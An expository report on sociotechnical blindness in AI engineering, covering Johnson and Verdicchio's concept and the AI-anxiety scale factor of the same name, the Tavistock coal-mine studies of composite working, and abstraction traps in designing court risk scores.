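# Sociotechnical blindness in AI engineering: designing autonomous systems as if people were not part of them

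## What sociotechnical blindness means

Sociotechnical blindness is the habit of treating an AI system as only software and hardware, overlooking the people and institutions that build it, run it, correct it and give its output meaning. Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo named it in 2017. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others had recently warned that AI could get out of control, and Johnson and Verdicchio thought that much of this fear was misdirected, partly because people talked about AI as if no humans were involved. The word "sociotechnical" goes back to studies of British coal mines around 1950.

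The idea applies beyond the debate about fear of AI. Anyone who designs, tests or regulates an AI product has to decide what the product includes, and that decision affects which failures they look for.

### The program and the system around it

Johnson and Verdicchio defined the term slightly differently in two 2017 papers. *AI Anxiety* defines it as a failure to see the human settings in which programs operate. *Reframing AI Discourse* defines it more broadly, as "blindness to all of the human actors involved and all of the decisions necessary" to make AI systems. The first definition concerns blindness to the people who surround a program today, and the second adds those who shaped it earlier, such as the funders who backed one line of research over another and the programmers who chose its parameters.

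Both papers depend on a distinction between two things that people call "AI". A computational artefact is a program and the hardware it runs on, including any sensors and moving parts. It may be software that only exchanges digital data, a thermostat that also senses its surroundings, or a robot that also moves through them. An AI system is the artefact, the people who work with it, and the social arrangements they work within.

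Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a trading program in a stock exchange. On its own, the program is code that turns some numbers into other numbers. It cannot buy a share, because shares are bought on an exchange, among people who own companies, want money and honour contracts. They point out that the program needs somebody to put it into the exchange and needs the people there to recognise its output as a bid.

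These are different kinds of need. Installing, monitoring and repairing a program is work, and the amount of it can be measured over time. Recognition depends on shared meaning. Johnson and Verdicchio give two further examples: a new electronic currency becomes money only when enough people accept it as money, and a drone strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one. Better software would not remove this dependence on people, but an engineer can learn very little from it about how many operators a drone requires.

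Johnson and Verdicchio find it inadequate to treat people as part of the artefact's environment, where a command typed by a user is input much like a humidity reading from the soil. In a military operation, people choose when to launch the drone, what instructions to give it at the start, and whether to change them or call it back. Programmers can automate the return to base, but someone still has to decide whether to send the drone at all, and under what conditions.

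Later writers have defined the social part more exactly. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt three components from the philosophy of technology: technologies, human agents and institutions. By institutions they mean rules, whether laws or habits, not organisations. Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether the arrangement treats people fairly depends partly on the algorithm's error rates, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal. An engineer could not learn either of those last two things from the code. Kudina and van de Poel also report van de Poel's 2020 proposal to add two components for AI: artificial agents that adapt to their surroundings, and technical rules that govern how they interact. Only people could learn in older sociotechnical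 systems, but AI can learn too, which makes it a more active part of the system than a furnace or a loom.

### Autonomy while the machine runs

Calling AI systems autonomous may seem odd if they always contain people. Johnson and Verdicchio accept the word, but only for the artefact and only while it is running. They reach their definition through a series of small examples.

It would be strange to call a program autonomous just because nobody intervenes while it works. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without intervention, but its designer fixed every step in advance, and those steps stay the same whatever happens outside the computer.

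Now take a program that connects to a server and buys shares in the best available company. The designers have written the criteria for "best" into the code, but they cannot say which company's shares the program will buy, because that depends on data that arrive during the run. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks the user to choose. Another version applies a built-in rule, such as selecting the company that comes first in the alphabet, the oldest, the newest, or one at random. Both versions select an action at run time, while the program is executing, but the second is more autonomous because it does so without a person.

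An artefact has run-time autonomy to the extent that it chooses its actions while running, based on conditions in its environment and without human intervention. A garden-watering machine, for example, can have different degrees of autonomy. If it runs on a timer, its owner has to switch it off after heavy rain and run it for longer in a drought. If it has a humidity sensor, the owner no longer has to watch the weather. With wheels and arms, it can also go round all the gardens in the neighbourhood, check the soil in each and fetch water where the ground is dry. Each addition reduces what the owner has to do while the machine runs or expands what the machine can do.

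The tie-breaking program also shows how a person can be part of a system without being visible in it. The investor no longer chooses between the two companies, but a programmer, whom the investor has probably never met, decided when designing the program that it would break ties alphabetically. Someone who watches only the run will see that nobody intervenes, and could easily make the mistake of thinking that nobody was involved.

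Autonomy of this kind makes a machine harder to predict, mainly because people stop watching it. The owner of the roaming garden robot knows that it is watering somewhere but not where. With the alphabetical rule, anyone who has the code and the market data can work out the next purchase. If the rule instead uses a random number that the program computes from the millisecond at which it started, even the designers cannot predict the purchase. Johnson and Verdicchio stress that a machine's sensors, moving parts and program limit this unpredictability. A Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot, may turn left or right unexpectedly, but it will not climb the wall. Microsoft's Twitter bot picked up racial slurs from the people who wrote to it, but it did not learn to use internet banking. The limits on a floor cleaner rule out nearly everything that could worry anyone, but those on a program that can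 write and run other programs are far looser.

None of this resembles autonomy in people, which Johnson and Verdicchio tie to freedom and the capacity to follow moral rules. They think non-experts who hear a machine called autonomous tend to imagine something with a will and interests of its own.

The phrase "without human intervention" in their definition does not distinguish between stepping in to help a machine and stepping in to tell it what to do. Researchers who study how people and machines work together separate the two. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. They were responding to a report on autonomy by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The first myth on their list is that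 autonomy is a single quantity.

*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy lies in replacing the owner's directions about when and where to vacuum, rather than in the vacuuming, which any vacuum cleaner does. A model that sets its own timetable and plans its own route, but jams on the first loose cable and waits for someone to free it, has a great deal of self-directedness and hardly any self-sufficiency. The reverse is true of a model that recharges itself, empties its own dustbin and backs out of any tangle, but starts only when the owner presses a button and cleans only the room the owner has picked. A manufacturer could call either one "autonomous". The self-scheduling model may disappoint its buyer more, because it will choose to clean when nobody is at home to free it. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore hold that designers have to balance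 the two properties.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who complain of sociotechnical blindness can mean at least three different claims by it, and a person can accept one and reject the others without contradiction.

The dependence claim is that AI systems described as autonomous rely on people. Much of it can be tested by counting how many people monitor, label, repair and correct, how many hours they work and how often they step in, and by observing what happens when they stop. A system that ran for a long period without any of this work, and did its job as well as before, would count against the claim. But if having once had a designer is enough to make a system dependent on people, then every machine qualifies and no observation could count against the claim. It is worth testing only for a stated period and kind of work. Johnson and Verdicchio sometimes rely on the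 broad version, as when they write that humans are always part of the system and include whoever manufactured the thermostat.

The design claim is that treating people as peripheral makes a system perform worse or less safely. This does not follow from the fact that the system depends on people. An office heating system depends on the caretaker who sets the temperature, but an engineer who never considered the caretaker might still have designed an excellent boiler. Supporting the claim would require comparing teams with the same task and similar technology, where one designed around the people involved and the other fitted them in afterwards. Accident reports help to show how neglect leads to harm, but they are a weaker guide to how often it does, because investigators rarely write up neglectful designs that worked. Cases in which removing people from a task improved the results would count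 against the claim, as would an extensive effort to involve users that did not change performance.

The forecast claim is that future AI, however capable, will still depend on human decisions and work. Present-day systems provide only indirect evidence about this. The most useful evidence would show whether, as machines improve, the human work behind a given task falls towards zero, levels off, or turns into another kind of work. An AI system that built, deployed and maintained its successors without any human decisions would refute the claim. Johnson and Verdicchio argue for it mainly on the ground that people will have to make many decisions in developing any advanced AI, but that does not settle whether people will still be needed once it exists.

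One of the claims can be true when another is false. Evidence that today's self-driving cars need remote helpers doesn't show that driverless transport is impossible, because it concerns only the present. Evidence that machines need less help every year also doesn't show that engineers can safely ignore the people who still give it. Those people may matter more than before if the cases that reach them are the hard ones.

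### Who is supposed to be blind

In their 2017 papers, Johnson and Verdicchio mostly criticise people who talk and write about AI. They say that sociotechnical blindness lets AI researchers believe that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. Their examples are texts about the future by Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write on the dangers of advanced AI, and in *AI Anxiety* they add the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They describe the public and the media mainly as people misled by such talk. They therefore recommend that researchers change their language by saying whether they mean the artefact or the system and explaining what they mean by "autonomous". Johnson and Verdicchio are concerned about misplaced fear, which they think may end up impeding AI research.

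These two papers hardly address whether the same blindness leads engineers to build worse systems. They contain no observations of engineers at work and no comparison of designs. Close reading of a few speculative texts can show that those texts leave people out, but not that the team behind a warehouse robot forgot about the warehouse staff. An engineer who draws a control loop without the maintenance crew may know every one of them by name and leave them out because the diagram doesn't need them. The omission does damage only if it carries over into decisions about what to build, test and pay for.

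Other writers do criticize designers. Bradshaw and colleagues said in 2013, four years before the term existed, that the designers of so-called autonomous systems had "succumbed to myths of autonomy". One of the myths they list, that full autonomy removes the need for human collaboration once it is achieved, is very close to sociotechnical blindness as a design error. Kudina and van de Poel advise designers to consider the setting that will receive the technology, and to treat that setting's rules as part of what they design, or at least as something they can try to influence. This advice rests on the claim that designers leave people out of their designs, and its value depends on evidence that neither of the 2017 papers was meant to provide.

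### The psychological scale of the same name

Most recent journal articles that mention "sociotechnical blindness" use the phrase in a different sense from this report. In psychology and health research, it is the name of one part of a questionnaire about fear of AI. Wang and Wang developed the questionnaire, tested it on 301 respondents and described it in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022), first published online in 2019. Its 21 statements fall into four groups, or factors: eight about learning to use AI, six about losing jobs to it, three about humanlike machines, and four under the heading "sociotechnical blindness".

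Those four statements measure worry about misuse and loss of control. One of them, quoted in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (Jin, Wu and Jin, 2026), is "I worry that AI technology/products may be abused or misused". *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025), a study that gave the questionnaire to Chinese twins, summarises the factor as worry that AI will malfunction, be misused, cause unforeseen problems, or act on its own beyond human oversight. The statements do not test whether respondents overlook people, or whether they know who trains, monitors or repairs an AI product.

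For Johnson and Verdicchio's purposes, the four statements even mix opposite attitudes, and a high total could come from either. Someone who fears misuse is thinking about the people who might be responsible for it, and Johnson and Verdicchio recommend that kind of concern when they tell readers to "follow the humans". Fear of machines that act beyond all oversight is closer to what they regard as a symptom of blindness, though a person can have this fear while knowing a good deal about how engineers work.

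The name has nonetheless misled some of the scale's users, whose descriptions of the factor fit the word "blindness" better than they fit the scale's questions. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the factor as people's lack of knowledge about AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* (2026), a study of nursing students, takes it to reflect an inability to understand AI's inner workings.

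The confusion matters most where a study appears to confirm Johnson and Verdicchio's 2017 thesis that people who overlook the human side of AI grow afraid of it. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults and found "sociotechnical blindness" to be one of the two strongest predictors of general anxiety about AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.36. The other was technoparanoia, the suspicion that AI serves surveillance and control, at 0.35. But they define sociotechnical blindness as the sense that *others* neglect AI's social risks. Their sample statement is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI," and somebody who strongly agrees with it is complaining of blindness in other people. The study therefore shows that people who think society is careless about AI are also more anxious about it. AI users scored slightly higher on this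 factor than non-users, 3.50 against 3.32 on a five-point scale, which fits a measure of concern better than a measure of ignorance. To test the 2017 thesis, a researcher would have to ask respondents what they know about the people behind AI products and see whether those who know least are the most afraid.

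## The coal-mine studies and the idea of designing people and machinery together

The claim that a system performs worse when its designers treat people as peripheral is older than AI. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, arrived at it through studies of British coal mines that began in 1949. Eric Trist, one of the Institute's founders, recounts this history in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). According to Trist, coal was then the country's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. The mines were getting more machinery, but productivity was not rising in step. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five.

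### How longwall mining divided the job

Before mechanization, a small group of miners did the whole job on a short stretch of coal. Mechanized mines used coal-cutting machines and conveyor belts on a much longer face, called the longwall, with a much larger team. Managers divided the team's work into single tasks and spread them over three shifts.

On a typical longwall of the 1950s, cuttermen used electrical machines to cut a slot under the coal, scufflers cleared the slot out, and a driller prepared the coal for blasting. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the loosened coal on to a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward while stonemen lengthened the tunnels. Then the cycle started again. If the fillers left coal on the face, the pullers could not do their job until somebody had shovelled it away. There was little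 chance to catch up, because the pit wound no coal to the surface at night.

Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, published the first analysis in 1951 as *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. They argued that the new method had broken up the small groups miners relied on underground, and that the men protected themselves in ways that reduced output. Each man looked after his own stretch, shifts blamed one another, and men stayed at home to recover. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, an introduction to the paper, describes a technology that tore apart the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit.

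In a later chapter on higher mechanisation, Trist, Higgin and colleagues also point out that the longwall had mechanised the preparation of the coal further than getting it out or moving the face forward. A faster cutting machine is not much use if men have to clear the coal with shovels. They argue that this uneven mechanisation strained relations among the men, which in turn kept the mine from getting the results it had expected.

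Trist also blamed a habit of design. Engineers, he wrote in 1981, "would design whatever organization the technology seemed to require", and everyone concerned accepted this as the rule. Nobody counted what he called the "people cost". Employers assumed that they could make up for it with better conditions and later friendlier management, neither of which changed the jobs. This is close to sociotechnical blindness. The engineers knew that men would work the face, but they overlooked how dividing the job would change the way the men did it. Trist had by then spent thirty years arguing for the alternative, so his description of the engineers is hardly neutral.

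Trist had first seen that alternative in South Yorkshire, when Bamforth went back to his old colliery and found miners working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in groups that swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men had proposed how to staff it. Trist recalls low absence, few accidents and high productivity. The National Coal Board's regional board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. It said self-governing groups might do well on the Haighmoor's short faces but would not be feasible on longwalls.

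### Two panels in one seam

The researchers eventually found a coalfield in Durham that would accept them, where groups of 40 to 50 men each worked an ordinary three-shift longwall as a single team. The miners called this "composite" working. One such team was enough to refute the board's view that it could not be done, but finding out whether it was better required a comparison.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues' revision of two chapters from their 1963 book, compares a composite panel with a conventional one. A panel was a pair of 80-yard faces on either side of a main tunnel. The panels were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and had the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs.

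| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Absence, as share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles lagging at end of filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule at that point | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks run before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per manshift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
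| Estimated potential per manshift | 4.5 tons | 5.6 tons |

Much of the difference came from what Trist and colleagues call "made work", the extra labour that one group created for another. Management paid the conventional cuttermen by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers earned by the ton and took little care in setting the roof supports, which the pullers later had to take down. The pullers left those supports lying in the path of the cutting machine. The men who had to do the extra work had no reason to object, because management paid them for it separately. The price list for the panel had 170 items, and the first-line supervisors spent much of their time haggling over it.

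The conventional team spent 32% of its time at the face on work outside the production cycle. Only 7 percentage points of that were unavoidable, and the other 25 were made work. The pullers spent the largest share of their time on work outside the cycle, 62%, partly because the fillers left an average of 11% of the coal on the face.

On the composite panel the figure was below 1%. All 41 men shared one paynote equally, with a price list of seven items, and up to 42% of what they could earn depended on output. Since the men also rotated through the jobs, a man who left a mess might have to clear it up himself a fortnight later.

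Composite working also helped the team to recover from trouble. A conventional group that finished early could not start the next job, which belonged to another group, so the cycle could fall behind but never get ahead. The composite men carried on with whatever came next. Management had to send reinforcements when the conventional panel fell behind, but the composite panel never needed any. The composite panel's regular running and lower absence both fit this account. The conventional miners, who could not swap out of a bad place, missed 4.3% of shifts without giving a reason, against 0.4% on the composite panel. Accidents accounted for another 6.8% against 3.2%, and sickness and other causes for 8.9% against 4.6%.

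A composite miner produced about 50% more coal per shift than a conventional miner, but the two panels worked under different conditions. The composite panel's part of the seam had more coal, 26 inches against 21, but also more stone running through it, 6 inches against 1.5. The conventional pit's haulage, which carried the coal away from the face, was also less efficient. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency and compared the actual output with that. The composite panel produced 5.3 of a possible 5.6 tons, or 95%, while the conventional panel produced 3.5 of a possible 4.5, or 78%.

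They also give a lower figure of 67% for the conventional panel, which makes no allowance for its poor haulage and implies a potential of about 5.2 tons. Which figure is fairer depends on why the haulage was poor. The work organisation was partly responsible, because the pit kept taking men off maintenance to rescue faces that had fallen behind. But the haulage system was also too small for the number of faces it served, which had nothing to do with how the miners divided their work. If the conventional panel had worked at 95% of its potential, it would have gained about 0.8 tons per manshift with the allowance for haulage and nearly 1.5 without it. The raw gap of 1.8 tons therefore overstates the effect of organisation and may be more than double it.

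The conventional panel's managers did not know anything was wrong. They had recommended it to the researchers as a normal, well-established face, and when they saw the results they at first attributed them to special circumstances. The lowest-ranking official responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the coal face, and he thought his main problem was that the men bargained too hard. The manager of the composite pit remarked, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit," and one of the three shift overseers there turned out to be unnecessary.

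### A closer comparison

The teams in the first comparison differed in pay, job rotation, who coordinated the work, and which pit they worked in. Trist and colleagues then compared the same composite panel, No. 2, with No. 1, a neighbouring panel in the same pit that differed from it much less. The two panels had the same machinery, haulage and wage agreement, and their men were equally qualified and experienced. The men in each team had chosen one another, shared one paynote, and carried on with the next task when they finished their own.

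But they had drifted into different ways of working. The men of No. 1 split into one team for each face, and most kept to one job in one place. On No. 2, one group of 20 men did the filling while another 20 did the pulling and stonework. The two groups swapped every fortnight, and individuals moved about freely.

Over 20 months, No. 2 consistently got out 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal than No. 1, a difference of only 20 or 30 tons a week. The gap in absence was clearer, especially near the end, when the coal had become thinner and the stone thicker, and each filler had to move 17.5 tons per shift. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 and stayed about the same on No. 2.

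The researchers traced this to how the teams dealt with delays. On No. 1, the men who inherited a backlog insisted on clearing it before their shift ended so they wouldn't burden their workmates. The men on No. 2 knew the other shifts from experience and let the next two or three absorb the backlog. They also adjusted the rotation when conditions got rough, putting the most experienced men in the most critical jobs and keeping the less fit out of the worst places.

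The difference in output is small compared with that in the first comparison. Although most of its men stuck to one job, No. 1 also ran for more than 15 months before losing a cycle, and both panels produced around 5.3 tons per manshift. Job rotation therefore cannot explain most of the composite panel's lead over the conventional one. The more likely causes are things both composite teams had and the conventional team lacked, above all the shared paynote and the freedom to carry on with the next task. These two comparisons cannot separate the effects of those causes. Separating them would require a panel with shared pay but strictly separate tasks, or one with separate pay and no fixed tasks.

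### Joint optimisation

At first the Tavistock researchers spoke of finding the best "match" between the social and technical sides of work. In the 1960s Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, developed this idea into joint optimisation while working on a Norwegian project on industrial democracy. Joint optimisation means designing the two sides together for the best fit, instead of perfecting one and adapting the other to it. As Trist explains Emery's reasoning, machinery obeys the laws of nature and people have purposes of their own, but both are needed to bring coal to the surface. Optimising only one side gives less than the best result for the whole.

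Part of the argument for joint design follows from simple logic. Suppose output depends on the machinery, *m*, and on the way people organise their work, *s*. An engineer chooses the best *m* for the organisation he has in mind, and managers then choose the best *s* for that machinery. Choosing *m* and *s* together cannot give a worse result, because the pair chosen separately is still available. It gives a better one only if a different organisation would have called for different machinery. Emery makes the stronger claim that optimising one side *will* fall short. But if the same machine is best however people organise their work, choosing it first gives just as good a result, and designing both together only takes longer.

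The Durham panels are not enough to establish how often that happens, because the miners changed *s* but not *m*. They are evidence that organisation matters once the machinery is there, but not that engineers would have built a better coal cutter if they had thought about the miners first.

A project in the East Midlands came closer to testing the idea. W. V. Sheppard, an area manager, invented a machine that both cut and loaded coal, and planned a system of continuous mining around groups of 20 to 25 men who did every job on one shift for the same daily wage. Trist reports unusually high productivity and satisfaction, but offers no matched comparison. The research stopped after a new divisional chairman took over, who saw the project purely as a trial of Sheppard's machine and judged a rival machine more promising. The union negotiated special pay for operators of new equipment, management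 introduced separate bonuses, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

### Principles for designers

Trist lists seven principles behind the new kind of work organisation. The designer starts from a whole piece of work rather than a single job, and from the group rather than the individual. The group regulates itself, so supervisors no longer have to direct each member. People learn several skills, use their own judgement where they can, and complement the machine instead of serving as an extension of it. Finally, work should give both the person and the organisation more variety, whereas bureaucracy gives them less.

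The principle about skills rests on Emery's distinction between two ways of building in spare capacity. An organisation can make each job so narrow that it can replace anyone cheaply, which he called redundancy of parts, or it can train each person to do several jobs, which he called redundancy of functions. Redundancy of parts works well enough while conditions stay the same. No. 2 panel shows the advantage of redundancy of functions, because when the seam deteriorated, the men in the team could already fill each other's places.

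In 1976 Albert Cherns, a British social scientist, published a set of principles for sociotechnical design. One of them, "minimal critical specification", is that designers should first find out what is essential and then specify nothing more. They may need to be precise about what has to be done, but seldom about how. The composite panels worked in roughly this way, with management deciding which jobs had to be filled and the team deciding who would fill them.

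Cherns also wanted people to deal with problems as close as possible to where they arise. Emery had already worked out a method for checking this at a Norwegian paper mill. A group of workers, technicians and supervisors lists the stages the material passes through, then looks for the key "variances", meaning departures from plan that significantly affect output, quality or costs. For each one, they ask who can control it. On the conventional longwall, coal that the fillers left on the face was a key variance, but only management could act on it. A composite team could deal with it before the shift ended.

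### How far to trust the results

Trist and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one conventional and one composite panel. They expected the better conventional faces to beat the worse composite ones, and claimed to have established the direction of the effect, if not its size. They argued that close matching matters more than the number of cases. That would be convincing if the matching had been closer, but in the first comparison the pits, haulage and thickness of coal all differed. They had also picked the most extreme forms of organisation they found, so the difference between two ordinary faces would probably be smaller. The composite miners had chosen their own workmates, who may have been more reliable to begin with.

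The second comparison is better matched. No. 2 did better month after month, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same two teams were compared each time, so any lasting difference between them, such as a few unusually able men, would have produced the same steady gap.

Trist left out some of these qualifications in 1981, when he wrote that output on the composite face was 25% higher than on a comparison face "similar in every respect" except work organisation. The 25% figure is reasonable and close to the 22% advantage found by comparing the composite face's 95% of potential with the other face's 78%. But the researchers had to adjust for potential because the faces also differed in ways other than work organisation.

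The Tavistock researchers also wanted the idea to succeed. Mumford writes in *Socio-Technical Design* that the movement began with therapists, researchers and consultants who had helped war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life, and who thought that industry degraded many of its lower-ranking workers. Their projects were meant to improve bad working conditions as well as to increase knowledge (Mumford, 2006). This is a reason for caution about estimates such as a coalface's potential output, and about how the researchers explained failure, though it doesn't make a pit's absence records wrong. Trist attributed the setbacks in Yorkshire and the East Midlands partly to unconscious envy of the innovators, a kind of explanation under which opposition can never count as evidence of a fault in the idea.

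Kelly (1979), in *Job redesign*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, tested sociotechnical theory and two other theories of job redesign against published and original cases. Kelly concluded that, for most workers, performance improved because of changes in pay and control, job cuts and better working methods, rather than because the work had become more satisfying. Workers often had to work harder or lost their jobs as a result. Kelly acknowledged that this explanation had methodological and conceptual shortcomings but thought it fit the cases better than the older theories did.

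The coal panels give Kelly considerable support. The large gap in output appeared where the pay schemes differed, and it shrank to 2 or 3 percentage points where they were the same. Pay explains absence less well. Under strain, one-day absences doubled on one composite panel and hardly changed on the other, although both teams worked under the same agreement. Even if pay explained all of the extra coal, a modest form of the design claim would still hold. A pay scheme is one of the rules that Kudina and van de Poel count among a sociotechnical system's components, and here the same machinery produced much more under one set of rules than under another. But the Tavistock's explanation for the extra coal, which gives most of the credit to self-government, would be weaker.

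Later attempts to spread autonomous groups had mixed results, even by Trist's sympathetic account. In the 1970s an American mine tried one autonomous section, which did well on both productivity and safety. When the mine added a second, some inexperienced recruits got places there at the top rate of pay, and the resentment split the union and stopped the scheme from spreading. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, the automatic weaving sheds kept their group system for more than twenty years, while the non-automatic sheds slowly went back to the old ways. One very large organisation had 90 work teams over ten years, of which only two remained at the end. Trist blames most of these losses on layoffs and a lack of support from above, and says that teams faded once their founder left, even when they were making money. That may be true, but engineers have less reason to adopt a way of working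 if it depends on the protection of a senior manager.

### Group working and full automation

More machinery did not at first remove the problem the Tavistock researchers had found. Hugh Murray, who co-wrote the 1963 book, went back to the mines in the late 1960s and studied layouts with very advanced technology. Trist reports that Murray found specialised jobs and high absence widely disrupting production, and that attempts to teach the men several skills had little success.

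Group working in some form lasted much longer in British mining than Trist's account of early defeats might suggest. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' groups kept much of their control over their work through a series of managerial attacks, including new pay systems and new machines. They lost it when management imposed full automation and surveillance systems that made the work visible from outside. The researchers may have been looking at different things, since a team can lose a formal composite agreement and still decide many matters among its members.

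This ending bears on the forecast that even very capable machines will go on depending on human decisions and work. The composite panels did well when machines cut the coal and men shovelled it, so there was plenty of work to share out and there were plenty of problems that only the men at the face could foresee. Automation later removed much of the shovelling, while surveillance gave managers a view of the work that only the miners had once had. Allsop and Wray connect the end of the groups' autonomy with both changes. Because the two arrived together, the miners' loss of control is poor evidence that the machines no longer needed their judgement.

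## How people drop out of view in AI engineering

People disappear from AI projects more often through ordinary technical decisions than through forgetfulness. These decisions, most of them sensible on their own, turn a situation full of people into a problem a computer can solve. The people who build AI products know that somebody will use them, just as the engineers who planned the longwall knew that men would work it.

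A risk score for American courts shows how people drop out of view. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return, must pay bail, or has to wait in jail for the trial. In some courts, the judge first sees a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss later hearings. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use this score as their main example in a critique of research on fair machine learning. They are computer scientists and social scientists who worked in that field themselves.

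### From a courtroom to a number

The engineers begin by deciding where to draw the system's boundary. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, which they can describe completely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For the risk score, the obvious box contains a statistical model that takes in facts about the defendant and produces a probability. But courts release people, set bail or detain them, and those are the decisions that can be fair or unfair. If the engineers draw the boundary around the model, they have a problem they can solve, but they leave out the judge and the probation officer. In a court without a score, the probation officer would observe the defendant and advise the judge.

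The model then needs past cases to learn from, each reduced to a row of facts and a label for how it turned out. The label "failed to appear" is the same for a man who fled the state and a woman who could not get the morning off work. It leaves out the reason, and so any hint that a reminder or a bus ticket might have solved the problem. Selbst and colleagues suggest asking whether failure to appear is in practice a stand-in for being poor. People shape the inputs too, since an arrest record depends partly on the choices of police officers and prosecutors. Engineers often decide what the labels and inputs will represent without noticing, because they use whatever data they can get. Even a column headed "race" involves a choice. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text for data scientists, distinguishes the race a person identifies with from the race other people take them to be.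 If a clerk fills in the form by looking at the defendant, the column records only the second.

Next the engineers pick a number to improve. A common one, called AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who came. It measures how well the model sorts people, but not how much harm a mistake does or who suffers it. A defendant whom the model wrongly rates as high-risk may lose weeks in jail. When a company screens job applications, the same kind of error, wrongly letting a candidate through, gives the employer a little extra work, while wrongly rejecting a candidate ends that person's chances. An engineer who uses AUC in both settings will not see this difference in the number.

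Finally, the engineers test the model on old cases that they kept back during training, to check whether its predictions match the recorded outcomes. No judge takes part, so they cannot learn from this test what judges will do with the score. Some judges may defer to it because it looks rigorous, while others may ignore it or overrule it more readily for some defendants than for others.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the tool recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two racial groups, A and B. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but overrule 10% of the recommendations to release in group A and 30% in group B. The court then releases 63% of group A and 49% of group B, a gap of 14 percentage points that a test of the tool alone would not find.

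### Five abstraction traps

Abstraction means leaving out detail so that a general method can apply. Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps", which are ways abstraction goes wrong when the goal is social, such as fairness.

The courtroom calculation is a case of the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system over which fairness has to hold. A tool's makers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses their cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But even an unprejudiced judge who treats medium-risk defendants as high-risk out of caution has in effect moved the cut-off, and nobody has calculated the disparity at the new one. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, which here could be the model and the judge's response to it. They accept that including everyone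 connected with the score would lose the benefits of abstraction.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they assume that a tool made for one setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers had developed in France and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had planned for different electrical fittings and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Programmers are especially prone to this mistake because they are taught to admire reusable code. Machine learning also encourages it by grouping problems by type of task, so that the same classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or a bad hire. Even two courts may have such different concerns about fairness that a score does not transfer well between them. Researchers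 have techniques for adapting a model to a new setting, but these treat the change as a statistical shift, which poorly describes a change such as a different bail law.

The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates were unequal across groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each of them. Both sides can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and in each group a score flags 80% of those who will miss court, and 80% of its flags are correct. If 50 people in the first group will miss court, the score flags 50 people, ten of them wrongly. If 20 people in the second group will miss court, it flags 20, four of them wrongly. Among the people who would have come to court,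 the score has therefore wrongly flagged 10 of 50 (20%) in the first group and 4 of 80 (5%) in the second. One can prove mathematically that these two kinds of equality conflict when the groups differ in this way, but a court needs more than mathematics to choose between them.

A formula can also leave out the procedure that makes a decision fair. American regulators have a rule of thumb that an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Researchers turned this into a measure of bias. In law, however, the 80% figure is only the starting point. The employer can answer that its selection test relates to the job and that the business needs it, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

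New technology also changes the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. The sociologist Steve Barley studied the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals, where radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority. Once the scanners arrived, they also competed over who could run them and who could interpret the results. Defendants might also change in response to COMPAS, which relied partly on a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how many of a person's friends had been arrested. Anyone who guesses the purpose of that question has a reason to lie, and a model built for honest answers will then misjudge the risk. Selbst and colleagues consider this reaction likely but give no evidence that arrestees lied.

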